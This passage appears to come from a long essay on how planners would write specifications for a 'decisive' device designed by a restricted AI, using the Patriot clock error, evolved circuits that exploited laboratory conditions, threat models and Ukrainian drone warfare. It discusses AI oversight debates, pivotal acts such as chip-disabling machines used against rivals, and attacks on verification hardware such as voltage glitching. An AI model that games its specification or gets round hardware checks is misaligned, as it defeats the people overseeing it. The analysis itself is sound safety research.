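*The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* divides specification errors into two groups. In the first, the specification demands the wrong behaviour because its writers misunderstood a situation. In the second, the specification omits a situation, and the machine does something nobody planned. More careful checking may catch misunderstandings, but missing situations are harder to find. Berry (1997), in *Requirements Iceberg*, compares the difficulty to writing a contract that covers every unexpected situation in advance.

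Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists have long held that real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen, writing down every remote possibility would cost more than it was worth, and courts cannot verify some of the conditions the parties care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the instructions people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. In one of their examples, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase that appears in its path, because the reward does not account for the vase.

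A human worker under the same contract would probably walk round the vase. The worker knows what an employer would want, and customs and courts fill in terms the contract left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some comparable ability to fill gaps by drawing on human norms. A restricted AI would have very little of this ability, because its makers have deliberately kept it from modelling people, which takes much the same knowledge as filling gaps sensibly.

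A chemist may not need much sense of human norms to design a catalyst. For a machine used among people, against the wishes of some of them, terms left out of the specification would matter in many more situations. *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, by Kaindl and Ferdigg, addresses the harder case of specifying the goals of a superintelligence itself. Specifying one device is less ambitious, but the specification would still have gaps.

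Engineers who can correct a running system often discover requirements they left out. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied changes to the software requirements of seven spacecraft that followed unexpected events in flight. They found that the earlier requirements had seldom been wrong. Most of the changes added requirements to handle rare events or work around failing hardware. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski argue that engineers of complicated systems keep learning what they need during deployment and beyond. Planners who have one chance to use a device would have to discover such requirements beforehand.

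*Engineering and Software Engineering* makes a more basic objection to the division. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1989 that a formal specification could and should separate programmers from the world their programs serve. The paper replies that the two are inseparable, because the developers of a radiotherapy system, for example, have to think about how staff position and restrain patients, what the oncologist prescribes, and how patients behave. A defender of the division could answer that somebody has to think about these things, but not necessarily the person who writes the code. That seems right for stable equipment with a thorough specification, but much less so when developers find out what matters only by building the system.

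### Fixed limits and rates of exchange

A specification must also state how precisely the device has to meet each demand. The turnstile's 760-millisecond limit follows from a measurement of the damper, but its 250-millisecond limit follows from a judgement about how long a paying visitor should have to wait. A zoo willing to accept longer waits might have chosen 400. A programmer who sees only the two numbers cannot tell which one could change without causing trouble.

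Even the choice of a point within a tolerance can matter. Jackson and Zave note that a controller that locks the barrier at once and one that waits for most of the 760 milliseconds both satisfy the rule. They prefer the one that waits, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary, but a designer could not infer this preference from the numerical limit alone.

A decisive device would have many such quantities, and improving one usually worsens another. A heavier casing survives more damage but takes longer to make. If planners set every number strictly, there may be no design that meets them all. If they leave wide ranges, the AI has to make strategic judgements when it chooses within them, such as how much extra reliability is worth a month's delay. To make such judgements themselves, the planners could fix a limit, such as "must run for 100 days", or state a rate of exchange,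 such as "each extra day is worth up to $10 million".

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). His regulator wants a firm to produce something but doesn't know exactly what it will cost. The regulator can order a quantity, or offer a price per unit and let the firm produce until one more unit would cost more than the price. As an analogy, the planners are the regulator, the AI is the firm, and a stated rate of exchange is the price. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the price over the quantity is

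Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as the quantity grows. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each further unit usually adds less. The price is better when C″ is larger than the size of B″, and the fixed quantity is better when it is smaller. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the comparison if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, because it does equal harm under either instruction.

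Suppose planners want a device to run unattended for about 100 days. They expect an extra day beyond that to cost $10 million, but the true cost will be either $6 million or $14 million, with equal probability, so σ² is 16. Marginal cost rises by $0.5 million with each day, so C″ is 0.5. Given a rate of $10 million a day, the AI would design for 108 days if the cost is low and 92 if it is high.

If the value of an extra day falls by only $0.1 million with each day, then Δ = 16 × (−0.1 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 12.8. The stated rate is better than the fixed limit by $12.8 million on average, because the AI buys more days when they are cheap and fewer when they are expensive. But suppose a crew can reach the device only about once every 100 days. A shorter life then leaves a dangerous gap, and by day 108 another day is worth nothing. In this case B″ is −1.25 and Δ = 16 × (−1.25 + 0.5) / 0.5 = −24, so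 the fixed limit is better by $24 million.

By this reasoning, planners should set limits where falling a little short would ruin the plan, and state rates where more is always somewhat better. C″ is a fact about engineering, so the AI can estimate it. B″ depends on the crew's visits, and in a real plan it would depend on how rivals would exploit a gap, so only the planners can supply it.

The analogy is loose in some respects. Weitzman's firm seeks its own profit, whereas the AI has no costs of its own and might not follow the stated rate faithfully. His formula also treats marginal costs and benefits as straight lines near the expected quantity, which describes a sharp threshold poorly. And the planners could instead give the AI the whole curve of how much each day is worth. With the second set of numbers above, that would beat even the fixed limit by about $4.6 million. But if the curve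 fell steeply around day 100, the AI could infer that somebody comes at about that interval, and the restriction is meant to prevent such hints.

### Letting people choose among designs

The AI could instead return several designs, with their properties, and let the planners choose. It would leave out any design that another one equals or beats in every respect. The planners would never have to tell it what they value.

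Suppose the AI returns three designs that differ only in how likely they are to work and how long they take to build. A catastrophe could happen during building, so the planners multiply each design's chance of working by the chance that no catastrophe happens before it is built. The last three columns give the result for different monthly risks of catastrophe.

| Design | Chance it works | Months to build | 0.1% monthly risk | 1% monthly risk | 2% monthly risk |
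|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6 | 89.5% | 84.7% | 79.7% |
| B | 97% | 12 | 95.8% | 86.0% | 76.1% |
| C | 99% | 24 | 96.7% | 77.8% | 61.0% |

C is best at the lowest risk, B at 1 per cent and A at 2 per cent. The AI needs no view about the rivals to produce the first three columns. The planners need only judge which range the monthly risk falls in, since C is best below about 0.17 per cent, A above about 1.24 per cent, and B in between. If they had to state a rate of exchange in advance, they would have to commit to a single number without knowing which differences mattered.

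This works less well as the number of properties grows. If each of ten properties can take one of three values, there are 59,049 possible combinations, and as many as 8,953 could remain after discarding every design that another matches or beats on all ten. No committee could compare that many properly. Somebody would have to shorten the list, and if the AI did, it would be making part of the strategic choice.

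NASA used a similar division of labour to design an antenna for its Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and Derek Linden described the method in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011). Their program generated antenna shapes, simulated how each would radiate, scored the results against the mission's needs, then varied the best shapes and tried again. The program had no representation of the mission, and what the engineers wanted was encoded only in the scoring formula.

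After the team had evolved an antenna, a change of launch vehicle put the satellites into a much lower orbit, so the antenna now had to perform well in directions that had mattered less before. The team made small changes to the program, mostly to the scoring, and within a month had designed and built prototypes of two new antennas. Both performed acceptably in tests against the new specification.

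In the formula's terms, a fact in W had changed, people worked out what it meant for S, and the narrow program found new designs without being given any information about the orbit. That is good evidence that the exchange between requirement and design can be quick. But antennas are a favourable case, because engineers can simulate them accurately and measure prototypes in a test chamber. The mission's own managers also reported the new orbit before launch. Planners of a decisive device might learn that an assumption was false only when an opponent exploited it.

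### How many decisions people would have to take

Each round of this exchange takes human time, so Christiano's objection about the bottleneck applies here. If answering one question means consulting three more AI systems, and each of those needs one human answer in turn, five rounds produce 363 further questions. In the Arbital discussion, Christiano said that relying on human decisions would take a system from "maybe it's good enough" to obviously operating at a great disadvantage.

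Christiano's remedy was to turn the genie into an act-based agent. He would start with any genie that behaves safely when it consults people, and build a copy that consults them only occasionally. The rest of the time, the copy would predict their answer and act as if they had given it. He claimed that the copy would fail catastrophically only if the original would have done so or if the copy made a bad prediction. He thought it would rarely make a bad prediction that mattered, since predicting that people won't order their own deaths doesn't take a subtle understanding of human values.

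Yudkowsky accepted most of this as a conditional claim but doubted that the condition would hold, because he expected most genies worth building to be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments. He gave the example of ten barrels that a person can see inside and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, and the AI predicts "red", which is a reasonable guess from its evidence but an obvious mistake to the person. He also imagined that a person would say a particular important thing in at least one round out of a hundred. In any single round the best prediction is that the person will not say it, so an AI that always acts on the best prediction may never hear it.

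He did not think that consulting people put a genie at a disadvantage in computing power compared with a sovereign. He also wanted to keep people involved because some of what they want does not follow from any facts the AI could learn. For example, two equally competent reasoners might differ about how readily to give in to blackmail without either being wrong. The same is plausibly true of how many bystanders' lives to risk to shorten a delay by a month.

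In any case, a restricted AI could not use Christiano's remedy, because predicting its planners' answers would require the knowledge of people that its makers had tried to keep from it. Such an AI closely resembles what Arbital calls a behaviorist genie, which models human minds in only very limited ways but may still understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology. The planners would have to answer its questions themselves, and each gap it noticed in the specification would add another question.

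## Describing the conditions in which the device will be used

If the damper on the zoo turnstile leaked, some visitors could push through before the controller locked the barrier, even though the controller still met its specification. Planners of any device therefore have to specify the conditions the designer should allow for. These conditions, which engineers call the operating envelope, include the ranges of temperature, duration, location, handling and power supply within which the device must work.

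The envelope appears twice in the Zave–Jackson formula, once in the specification and once as a domain assumption. The specification includes "The device works between −20 and 50 degrees", and an AI can design for that. The domain assumption is "Nobody will use the device anywhere colder than −20 degrees". Only the planners can judge whether it is true, because they decide where the device will go.

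Nobody can predict conditions exactly, so engineers add a margin by designing for more extreme conditions than they expect. Suppose planners expect a temperature of 35 degrees, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3 degrees. If the variation follows a bell curve, a device that works up to 41 degrees will be within its limit about 97.7 per cent of the time. If there are twenty independent conditions, each with the same margin of two standard deviations, all twenty will stay within their limits only about 63 per cent of the time. Widening every margin to three standard deviations raises that to about 97 per cent, but usually adds weight, expense or delay.

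Such a margin covers variation in a condition that somebody has listed and understood. It may give no protection when people start using the device for a different job.

### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to the battery's software and explains the fault step by step.

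When the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where it should appear next. The computer then examines only that area, called the range gate. The system's clock counts tenths of a second since startup, so the computer must multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. It can't store 0.1 exactly, because its registers hold only 24 bits and 0.1 has endless digits in binary, as one third does in decimal. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated that the stored value is too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

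The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds. Dividing by 2²⁰ gives an error of 0.3433 seconds. GAO's calculations show how the error grows:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either shift is too large for the system to track the missile. Army officials said that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli recordings showed a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours, so the system would reach that limit after about 20 hours, and the shift would be 250 per cent after 100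 hours.

Skeel noticed that this doesn't fully explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by almost the same amount, the errors cancel. He found that they stopped cancelling because programmers adapting the old software to fast ballistic missiles added a more accurate way of converting the clock time but did not use it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

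The designers built the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. It was meant to move often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours at any one place. The false domain assumption was that somebody would switch each battery off within hours, as the need to hide would have ensured in Europe. In the Gulf, commanders used the batteries to guard airfields, ports and cities, which do not move, and crews left them on. If "a few hours" means four, the modified system could tolerate about five times the expected running time. That margin would be generous for most purposes, but the battery at Dhahran ran for about five times as long as the system could tolerate.

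The Army also kept this assumption after receiving evidence against it. Its Patriot office received the Israeli data on 11 February, but officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running their systems for eight hours or more. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but gave no number of hours because they presumed nobody would run a battery for long enough to matter. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Switching the system off and on takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock, so a warning to restart at least every few hours would have been enough.

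A restricted AI would probably have caught the arithmetic error if its specification had called for 100 hours of continuous running. If the specification had called for only a few hours, the AI would have had little reason to look for the error. The right number of hours depended on what the commanders wanted to defend, and it changed when they sent the system to another war.

### Circuits that used whatever was in the room

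The Patriot's developers failed to allow for a condition that the system later met. An automated search can instead produce a design that depends on an unrecorded condition that happened to hold during testing.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, described such a search for a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. His program generated fifty random designs, loaded each onto a real reconfigurable chip, measured how well it separated the tones, then bred and mutated the better ones. The designs could use 100 of the chip's cells but had no clock or outside components. This made the task hard, because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds and the tones' cycles are about 100,000 times longer. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

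Only 32 cells mattered to the final circuit. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic fields. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but 100 more generations restored perfect performance there.

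The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees it was exposed to during the search, centred on 31.2 °C. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At both temperatures the output became unsteady. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes the same weakness in a logic gate evolved for 27 °C, which gave a growing false signal as it was heated to 180 °C. Researchers then evolved a new gate for the higher temperature.

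Thompson's circuit was much less sensitive to the frequency of the input. The search had tested only two frequencies, but the output stayed steady at any frequency above 4.5 kilohertz or below 1.6. The circuit therefore scored well in the test with a wide margin for one condition and a narrow margin for another, and Thompson could not have worked out which was which from the score alone.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. Paul Layzell wanted one with a frequency of 25 kilohertz and no capacitors. He connected ten transistors through programmable switches and scored each circuit the search produced on the strength and frequency of its output. Ten of the twenty runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the tracks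 on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough over the two milliseconds that the test lasted.

Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody regarded as part of the experiment. In earlier tests, some worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

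Blind search doesn't use any understanding of why a design works, so its designs may rely on conditions that happen to hold only in the laboratory. An AI that understands electronics could do better, but it would still need to know the conditions in which people will use the device. As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every design on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He warned that this might fail, because no set of tests covers every combination of conditions.

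Planners could also list the few things the design may rely on and tell the AI to treat everything else as variable. This rule would probably have excluded the evolved radio, since nobody would have listed the neighbouring computers. But it would make some designs larger or less efficient. Thompson's circuit was so small partly because it could exploit every detail of its chip. Planners could also require the AI to report every condition its design depends on, then compare the report with the places where they plan to use the device. A restricted AI could identify these conditions because that is a question about physics.

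### What simulation leaves out

An AI that designs only in simulation cannot exploit a nearby computer unless somebody has included that computer in the simulation. Bird and Layzell note that people model only what they think is relevant, so a simulation could not have produced their radio. Simulation therefore guards against some accidental dependence on the surroundings, but it can also leave out something that the real device needs or that would impair it. When they simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

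AI agents can now meet specifications in simulation quickly and cheaply. *RFChipAgent* (2026) describes a system that chooses the structure of a radio circuit, sets up the tests and adjusts the design. One of its circuits for the 60-gigahertz band met every item on its specification, after a run that took about two hours and cost an estimated $156.20. These results are a simulator's predictions, not measurements of a manufactured chip.

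*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) goes further toward a product. In 80 hours, its agent took a chip for running AI models from a concept to a layout, the geometric plan that a factory needs. The paper stresses that a software update cannot fix a chip's bugs, so designers must cover every case from the start. It also lists the need for a very precise specification as a limitation of the system's predecessor.

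Meeting a specification in simulation is strong evidence of a device's real performance only if the simulator includes everything that matters in use. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI systems that design digital chips, calls the difference between simulated and real performance the "Sim-to-Silicon Gap" and describes the lack of industrial-grade benchmarks as the main barrier to adoption. NASA's evolved antennas worked outside simulation, but antennas and chips are among the products that engineers can simulate best. For a new kind of molecular machine, planners would have less reason to trust the simulator and would need more physical tests.

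### Indoors and in the open

The conditions a device must work in depend partly on which technology the planners choose. A brain scanner can stay in one building, where its owners control the temperature, power, vibration and staff. Chip-disabling machines would have to work wherever there are chips, whether in an air-conditioned data centre, a gaming computer in a damp flat, or a crate on a ship. In an essay published by MIRI, Yudkowsky calls GPU-burning machines "needlessly difficult to align" because they would have to work in such an open environment.

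The difference affects how much testing is needed. Testing every combination of the highest and lowest values of five conditions takes 32 tests, and with twenty conditions it takes more than a million. Engineers can often manage with far fewer tests by working out which conditions affect one another, but for a device used in the open they must first discover what the conditions are.

Humans can therefore make both the AI's task and their own easier by preferring a technology whose conditions of use are easy to describe. They can judge this without new science if they have a fair idea of where the device would be and who would handle it. They can even divide a technology so that its least predictable part stays indoors. For example, molecular machines could work inside a sealed factory and produce ordinary hardware, which people would then install. The specification for the machines would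 cover only conditions inside the factory, and people would deal with conditions outside it as they do with other hardware.

The preference for a device whose surroundings are easy to describe conflicts with the need for the device to suffice. The easier the surroundings are to describe, the more of the pivotal act people may have to carry out themselves. Emulation hardware operates in simple conditions, but it does nothing about rivals by itself. Machines that could stop rivals without their consent have to work in places the rivals control. Treaty hardware is in between, since data centres are orderly but their owners might rearrange them.

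The tension may be less severe for the simpler act that Yudkowsky prefers, but he does not name that act, so nobody else can describe the range of conditions in which it would be used.

### Whether an operator must always be present

A critic could accept that a simple envelope is valuable but deny that anyone can describe one for a truly new technology. One commenter made this objection to the idea of an AI that thinks only about small physical structures. They asked whether it would need a human operator as soon as it encountered an unexpected phenomenon, which would make it "a really fancy hammer".

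Many of the surprises during design are physical. For example, a molecule may stick where the calculation predicts that it won't. An AI that knows chemistry is better placed to explain this than a human operator is, and the restriction still lets it reason about matter, though not about people. It would still need many experiments. Another commenter thought powerful nanotechnology was probably possible but not on the first try, and expected many parts to fail at first, especially in their real operating environment.

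Surprises during use are harder, and engineers deal with some of them by choosing designs for which the details don't matter. One participant in a debate about nanotechnology gave the example of a water pipe, where nobody can predict the turbulence inside, but the tap still delivers water because the pipe keeps the turbulence within bounds. The other participant agreed that engineers work this way, but said they often need a lot of experiments to find such designs, as they did when learning to make reliable transistors.

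The objection is right that the AI cannot plan for everything in advance, but a human operator at every step is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Patriot's human operators couldn't see the clock error and had no reason to think that restarting the system would help. American commanders had decided against using external data recorders because they feared the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used them, and people who had time to study the recordings found the fault.

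People could continuously measure the conditions around a device with a single job in one building, but not around a vast number of machines spread over the planet. Those machines would need a safe default, such as stopping, for conditions outside their specified range. The planners would have to choose that default, and a machine that stops whenever it leaves the range may do too little to end the danger.

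### When there is only one full-scale use

The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each change shut a system down for at least an hour or two. It learned about Scuds from each launch, and after the war it ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only with time. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* reports that the Ariane 5 rocket exploded about forty seconds into its first flight in June 1996, after a decade of development that had cost $7 billion. Engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4, and the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the software allowed. In both cases, the first use outside the conditions the software was designed for exposed the mistake, and people could correct it afterwards.

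Planners of a decisive technology may get only one chance to use it. Yudkowsky writes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. His wider argument is that a dangerous AI that goes wrong on its first critical use could kill everyone before anybody learns from the mistake. Even if the AI were perfectly obedient, the planners would still have to get the device right the first time, because a failed attempt might warn rivals, use up the planners' lead or cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

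Planners could still learn a good deal from small tests. They could test a chip-disabling machine in a sealed room, against many kinds of hardware and at the extremes of its operating range. If it passed 299 independent tests without a failure, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, though that conclusion would hold only for the conditions in the room.

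Faults that grow with scale are harder to find. If the machines copy themselves, turning one into a thousand trillion takes about 50 doublings, whereas 20 doublings in a laboratory yield about a million. A test of 20 doublings would miss a copying error that does no harm until the fortieth, much as a short test would have missed the Patriot missile system's clock drift. Testers could run more doublings by destroying most of the machines after each one and letting the rest continue. This might reveal faults that build up over generations, but not faults that appear only when a thousand trillion machines are running at once.

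The acute risk period also continues during testing. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a month, a year of rehearsal brings about an 11 per cent chance that the device comes too late. A device with an 80 per cent chance of working would need to reach more than 90 per cent to justify the year. Yudkowsky counts the time limit and the single try as separate difficulties, each threatening on its own. For the planners, each makes the other worse, because the easiest protection against failing on the only try is a long series of rehearsals, which takes time.

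Some candidates can be tried on a small scale first. Governments could install treaty hardware in ten data centres, find out what breaks, and replace it before they rely on it. Developers could run one emulation at ordinary speed before they ran fifty at 10,000 times that speed. Chip-disabling machines would be much harder to try this way, because using them on one country's chips would alert every other country. Having to work at full scale the first time is therefore mainly a problem for technologies that depend on force and surprise, which are also the ones that must work in places their makers do not control.

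## Designing against opponents who adapt

Unlike the weather, opponents who learn what a device can withstand will look for something it can't. For the second premise, planners must therefore specify the opponents as well as the conditions of use, and describe them in a form the AI can use without predicting what anyone will do.

### Beating every attack in a class

Security engineers have a method for this. Instead of guessing which attack will come, they fix a class of attacks, A, and ask for one design that works against all of them:

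There is a design d such that, for every attack a in A, d works against a.

Requiring one design to work against every attack in A assumes that the opponent studies the design before choosing the worst attack available. An army that redesigns its equipment after each new attack meets a much weaker condition, that for every attack there is some design that works. Suppose a designer expects nine attackers in ten to use heat and one in ten to use a drill, and protects the device only against heat. The device survives nine times in ten until attackers learn to drill, and then it hardly ever does. If A contains both heat and drilling, the design has to withstand both, so the designer doesn't need to estimate how common each one is.

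The description of A is called the threat model, and the most precise threat models come from cryptography. In a standard definition of secure encryption, an attacker picks two messages of equal length, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to say which. The attacker knows the encryption method and may have any other messages encrypted first. The method is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing does noticeably better than guessing at random. The definition covers every strategy such an attacker could follow, including ones nobody has thought of, regardless of who the attacker is or what they want.

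But the definition covers only attackers who see messages. In the late 1990s Paul Kocher and his colleagues extracted keys from smart cards by recording how much power the cards used. Some chips work through a key one binary digit at a time, squaring a number for each digit and doing a further multiplication only if the digit is 1. The extra multiplication shows up in the recording, so the attacker can read off the key. The mathematics is still sound, but the attack lies outside the class. Engineers can respond by adding power measurements to A and making the chip do the same work whether the digit is 0 or 1.

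AI hardware has similar weaknesses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chips that run only software carrying the manufacturer's digital signature. An attacker who cannot forge the signature can disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, and an unprotected chip may then accept the attacker's software. The paper also considers a monitor that authenticates only a random sample of network traffic to reduce its workload. If its cryptographic circuits ran only for the sampled traffic, an attacker could detect when they were active and tamper with the unsampled traffic, so the circuits would probably have to run all the time.

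Whether to add such attacks to the class is a strategic judgement. Power measurements matter for a card that a thief has stolen, and much less for a computer that only trusted staff can touch. Resisting each added attack takes resources, as does each wider margin. The AI can work out what resources it would take to resist a drill, but not whether anyone will use one.

In the war in Ukraine, Russia moved outside the class of threats that a defence had been designed to meet. In April 2024 Brave1, a Ukrainian state defence-technology cluster, held a competition for drones that could bring down other drones. According to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, the requirement covered targets flying at up to 150 kilometres per hour and at altitudes up to 1,500 metres. An engineer could design for those numbers without knowing anything about Russian planning. Russia then built faster drones. Launches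 of drones flying at 240 to 500 kilometres per hour rose from about 450 in June 2026 to about 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*. When Ukraine tested a new generation of interceptors in July, several became hard to control at speeds that sometimes passed 400 kilometres per hour, and others crashed.

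### Making adaptation unprofitable

Planners could instead require that adapting not be worthwhile for opponents. The Reagan administration tried this for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), its research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, set out the tests in a February 1985 speech, and they became known as the Nitze criteria. Reagan later listed them in *National Security Decision Directive 261* as military effectiveness, survivability and cost effectiveness at the margin. A defence had to work, survive attacks on itself, and cost less to extend than to overcome.

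The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) explains why these tests deal with adaptation. In a crisis, an opponent might be tempted to strike first at a defence that could not survive an attack. If each extra warhead cost the Soviet Union more than it cost the United States to stop it, the Soviet Union would have a strong reason not to build more. The criterion is e < m, where m is what the opponent pays to get one more warhead through and e is what the defender pays to stop it. American analysts in the 1960s estimated that the earlier Nike-X system would need $20 of defence for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on missiles, so e was about twenty times m.

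A restricted AI could help with this test, because both costs depend mostly on engineering. For chip-disabling machines, m might be the cost of shielding one more data centre and e the cost of getting through the shield. The planners would have to tell the AI about shielding, but not who might build it. They would also have to judge whether cost would deter the opponent, since a government that thinks its survival is at stake might well pay twenty times as much as they do.

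Meeting the cost criterion also protects better against more of the same threat than against a new one. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 each, much less than the drones they bring down, according to Defence24. They easily met the criterion, and Russia responded by changing the drones it sends.

American officials had trouble applying the criteria even to their own plans. Early in 1987 the Pentagon proposed 210 satellites carrying ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 interceptors on the ground, for roughly $32 billion to $60 billion. That is between $10 million and $19 million per interceptor, but much of the money would pay for tracking systems and other fixed costs that would not rise with each additional interceptor. In *SDI Briefing*, a memorandum, Tobey and Steiner of the National Security Council staff reported that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary,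 feared that opponents of the programme would use the cost test to defeat any first deployment. They thought he had a limited but legitimate point. Their compromise kept the criterion but deleted specific cost comparisons from the policy guidance, which made the criterion much weaker as a specification.

The Pentagon's half-page paper on survivability had a different fault. It argued that the satellites faced only a limited threat from 32 Soviet missile-defence interceptors and 20 anti-satellite weapons. Tobey and Steiner noticed that it left out ballistic missiles that the Soviet Union could reprogram to hit satellites, reloads for the interceptors, and a large laser at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. A narrow threat model makes a device look survivable, which gives people who want to use the device a reason to choose one. Planners of a decisive technology would have the same incentive, with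 more at stake and probably fewer colleagues in a position to object.

The same difficulties have returned with Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that the programme's space-based interceptors would number from several thousand to tens of thousands and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They argue that Russia and China could easily deploy highly effective countermeasures. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, acknowledged in April 2026 that space-based interceptors might cost too much (Defense One, *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome*, 2026).

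### How fast opponents adapt

In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found a new version of the Excalibur artillery shell effective. The shell steers itself with GPS signals and motion sensors. It was 97 per cent reliable in the test, against a requirement of 90 per cent.

Excalibur shells worked well when Ukraine first fired them, but Russian forces then adapted their jamming, according to two confidential Ukrainian reports described in a New York Times article republished by The Japan Times (2024). The New York Times's figures, as given by Kyiv Post, cover nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, so a gun crew would have gone from firing about two shells per hit to about seventeen. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the data for the later months are incomplete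 and August fell in the middle of a counteroffensive. There is little doubt that the rate fell, since Ukraine's military stopped using the shells after it dropped below 10 per cent, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal.

The makers could have fully met their specification and still had this result. The shell depends on the domain assumption that it can receive satellite signals near the target, and the Russian army had the means and a strong reason to make that assumption false.

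Newer figures suggest adaptation now takes weeks. *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (CityNews, 2026) cites a French parliamentary analysis which found that opposing forces in Ukraine need six weeks on average to develop a countermeasure to a new technology. Some countermeasures need no new technology. Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, recalled that Ukraine learned to detect Russian drones by sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns, so the Russians flew the drones 400 metres higher, out of range.

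Defenders can recover too, though perhaps more slowly. According to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026), nearly half of Russia's jet-powered drones were getting through in early summer 2026, but by December Ukraine's General Staff reported intercepting 77.4 per cent of them. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, said that any advantage is temporary because somebody always finds a countermeasure eventually.

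Rivals who have never seen the planners' device would probably need more than six weeks to counter it. Russia and Ukraine face each other every day, and both have factories and soldiers that do little but solve these problems. But a decisive technology has to keep working for much longer than a guided shell. If its effect has to last fifty years, six-week cycles would give opponents more than 400 chances to defeat it, and even yearly cycles would give them fifty.

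Kazocins warned NATO countries against buying large stocks of today's best drones for a future war, and advised them to buy a service that keeps developing. Under this division of labour, the AI would likewise have to keep designing for years, and planners would have to keep revising the threat model instead of handing over a single specification.

### A worked specification for treaty hardware

Hardware that verifies limits on AI training is a good test of the method, because engineers have already written much of the specification. Petrie and Aarne's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would put each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what the chips do. Governments could then check one another's claims about AI training without seeing the models or trusting one another's inspectors with trade secrets.

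The table sets out a possible specification. The limit of 10²⁷ operations and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

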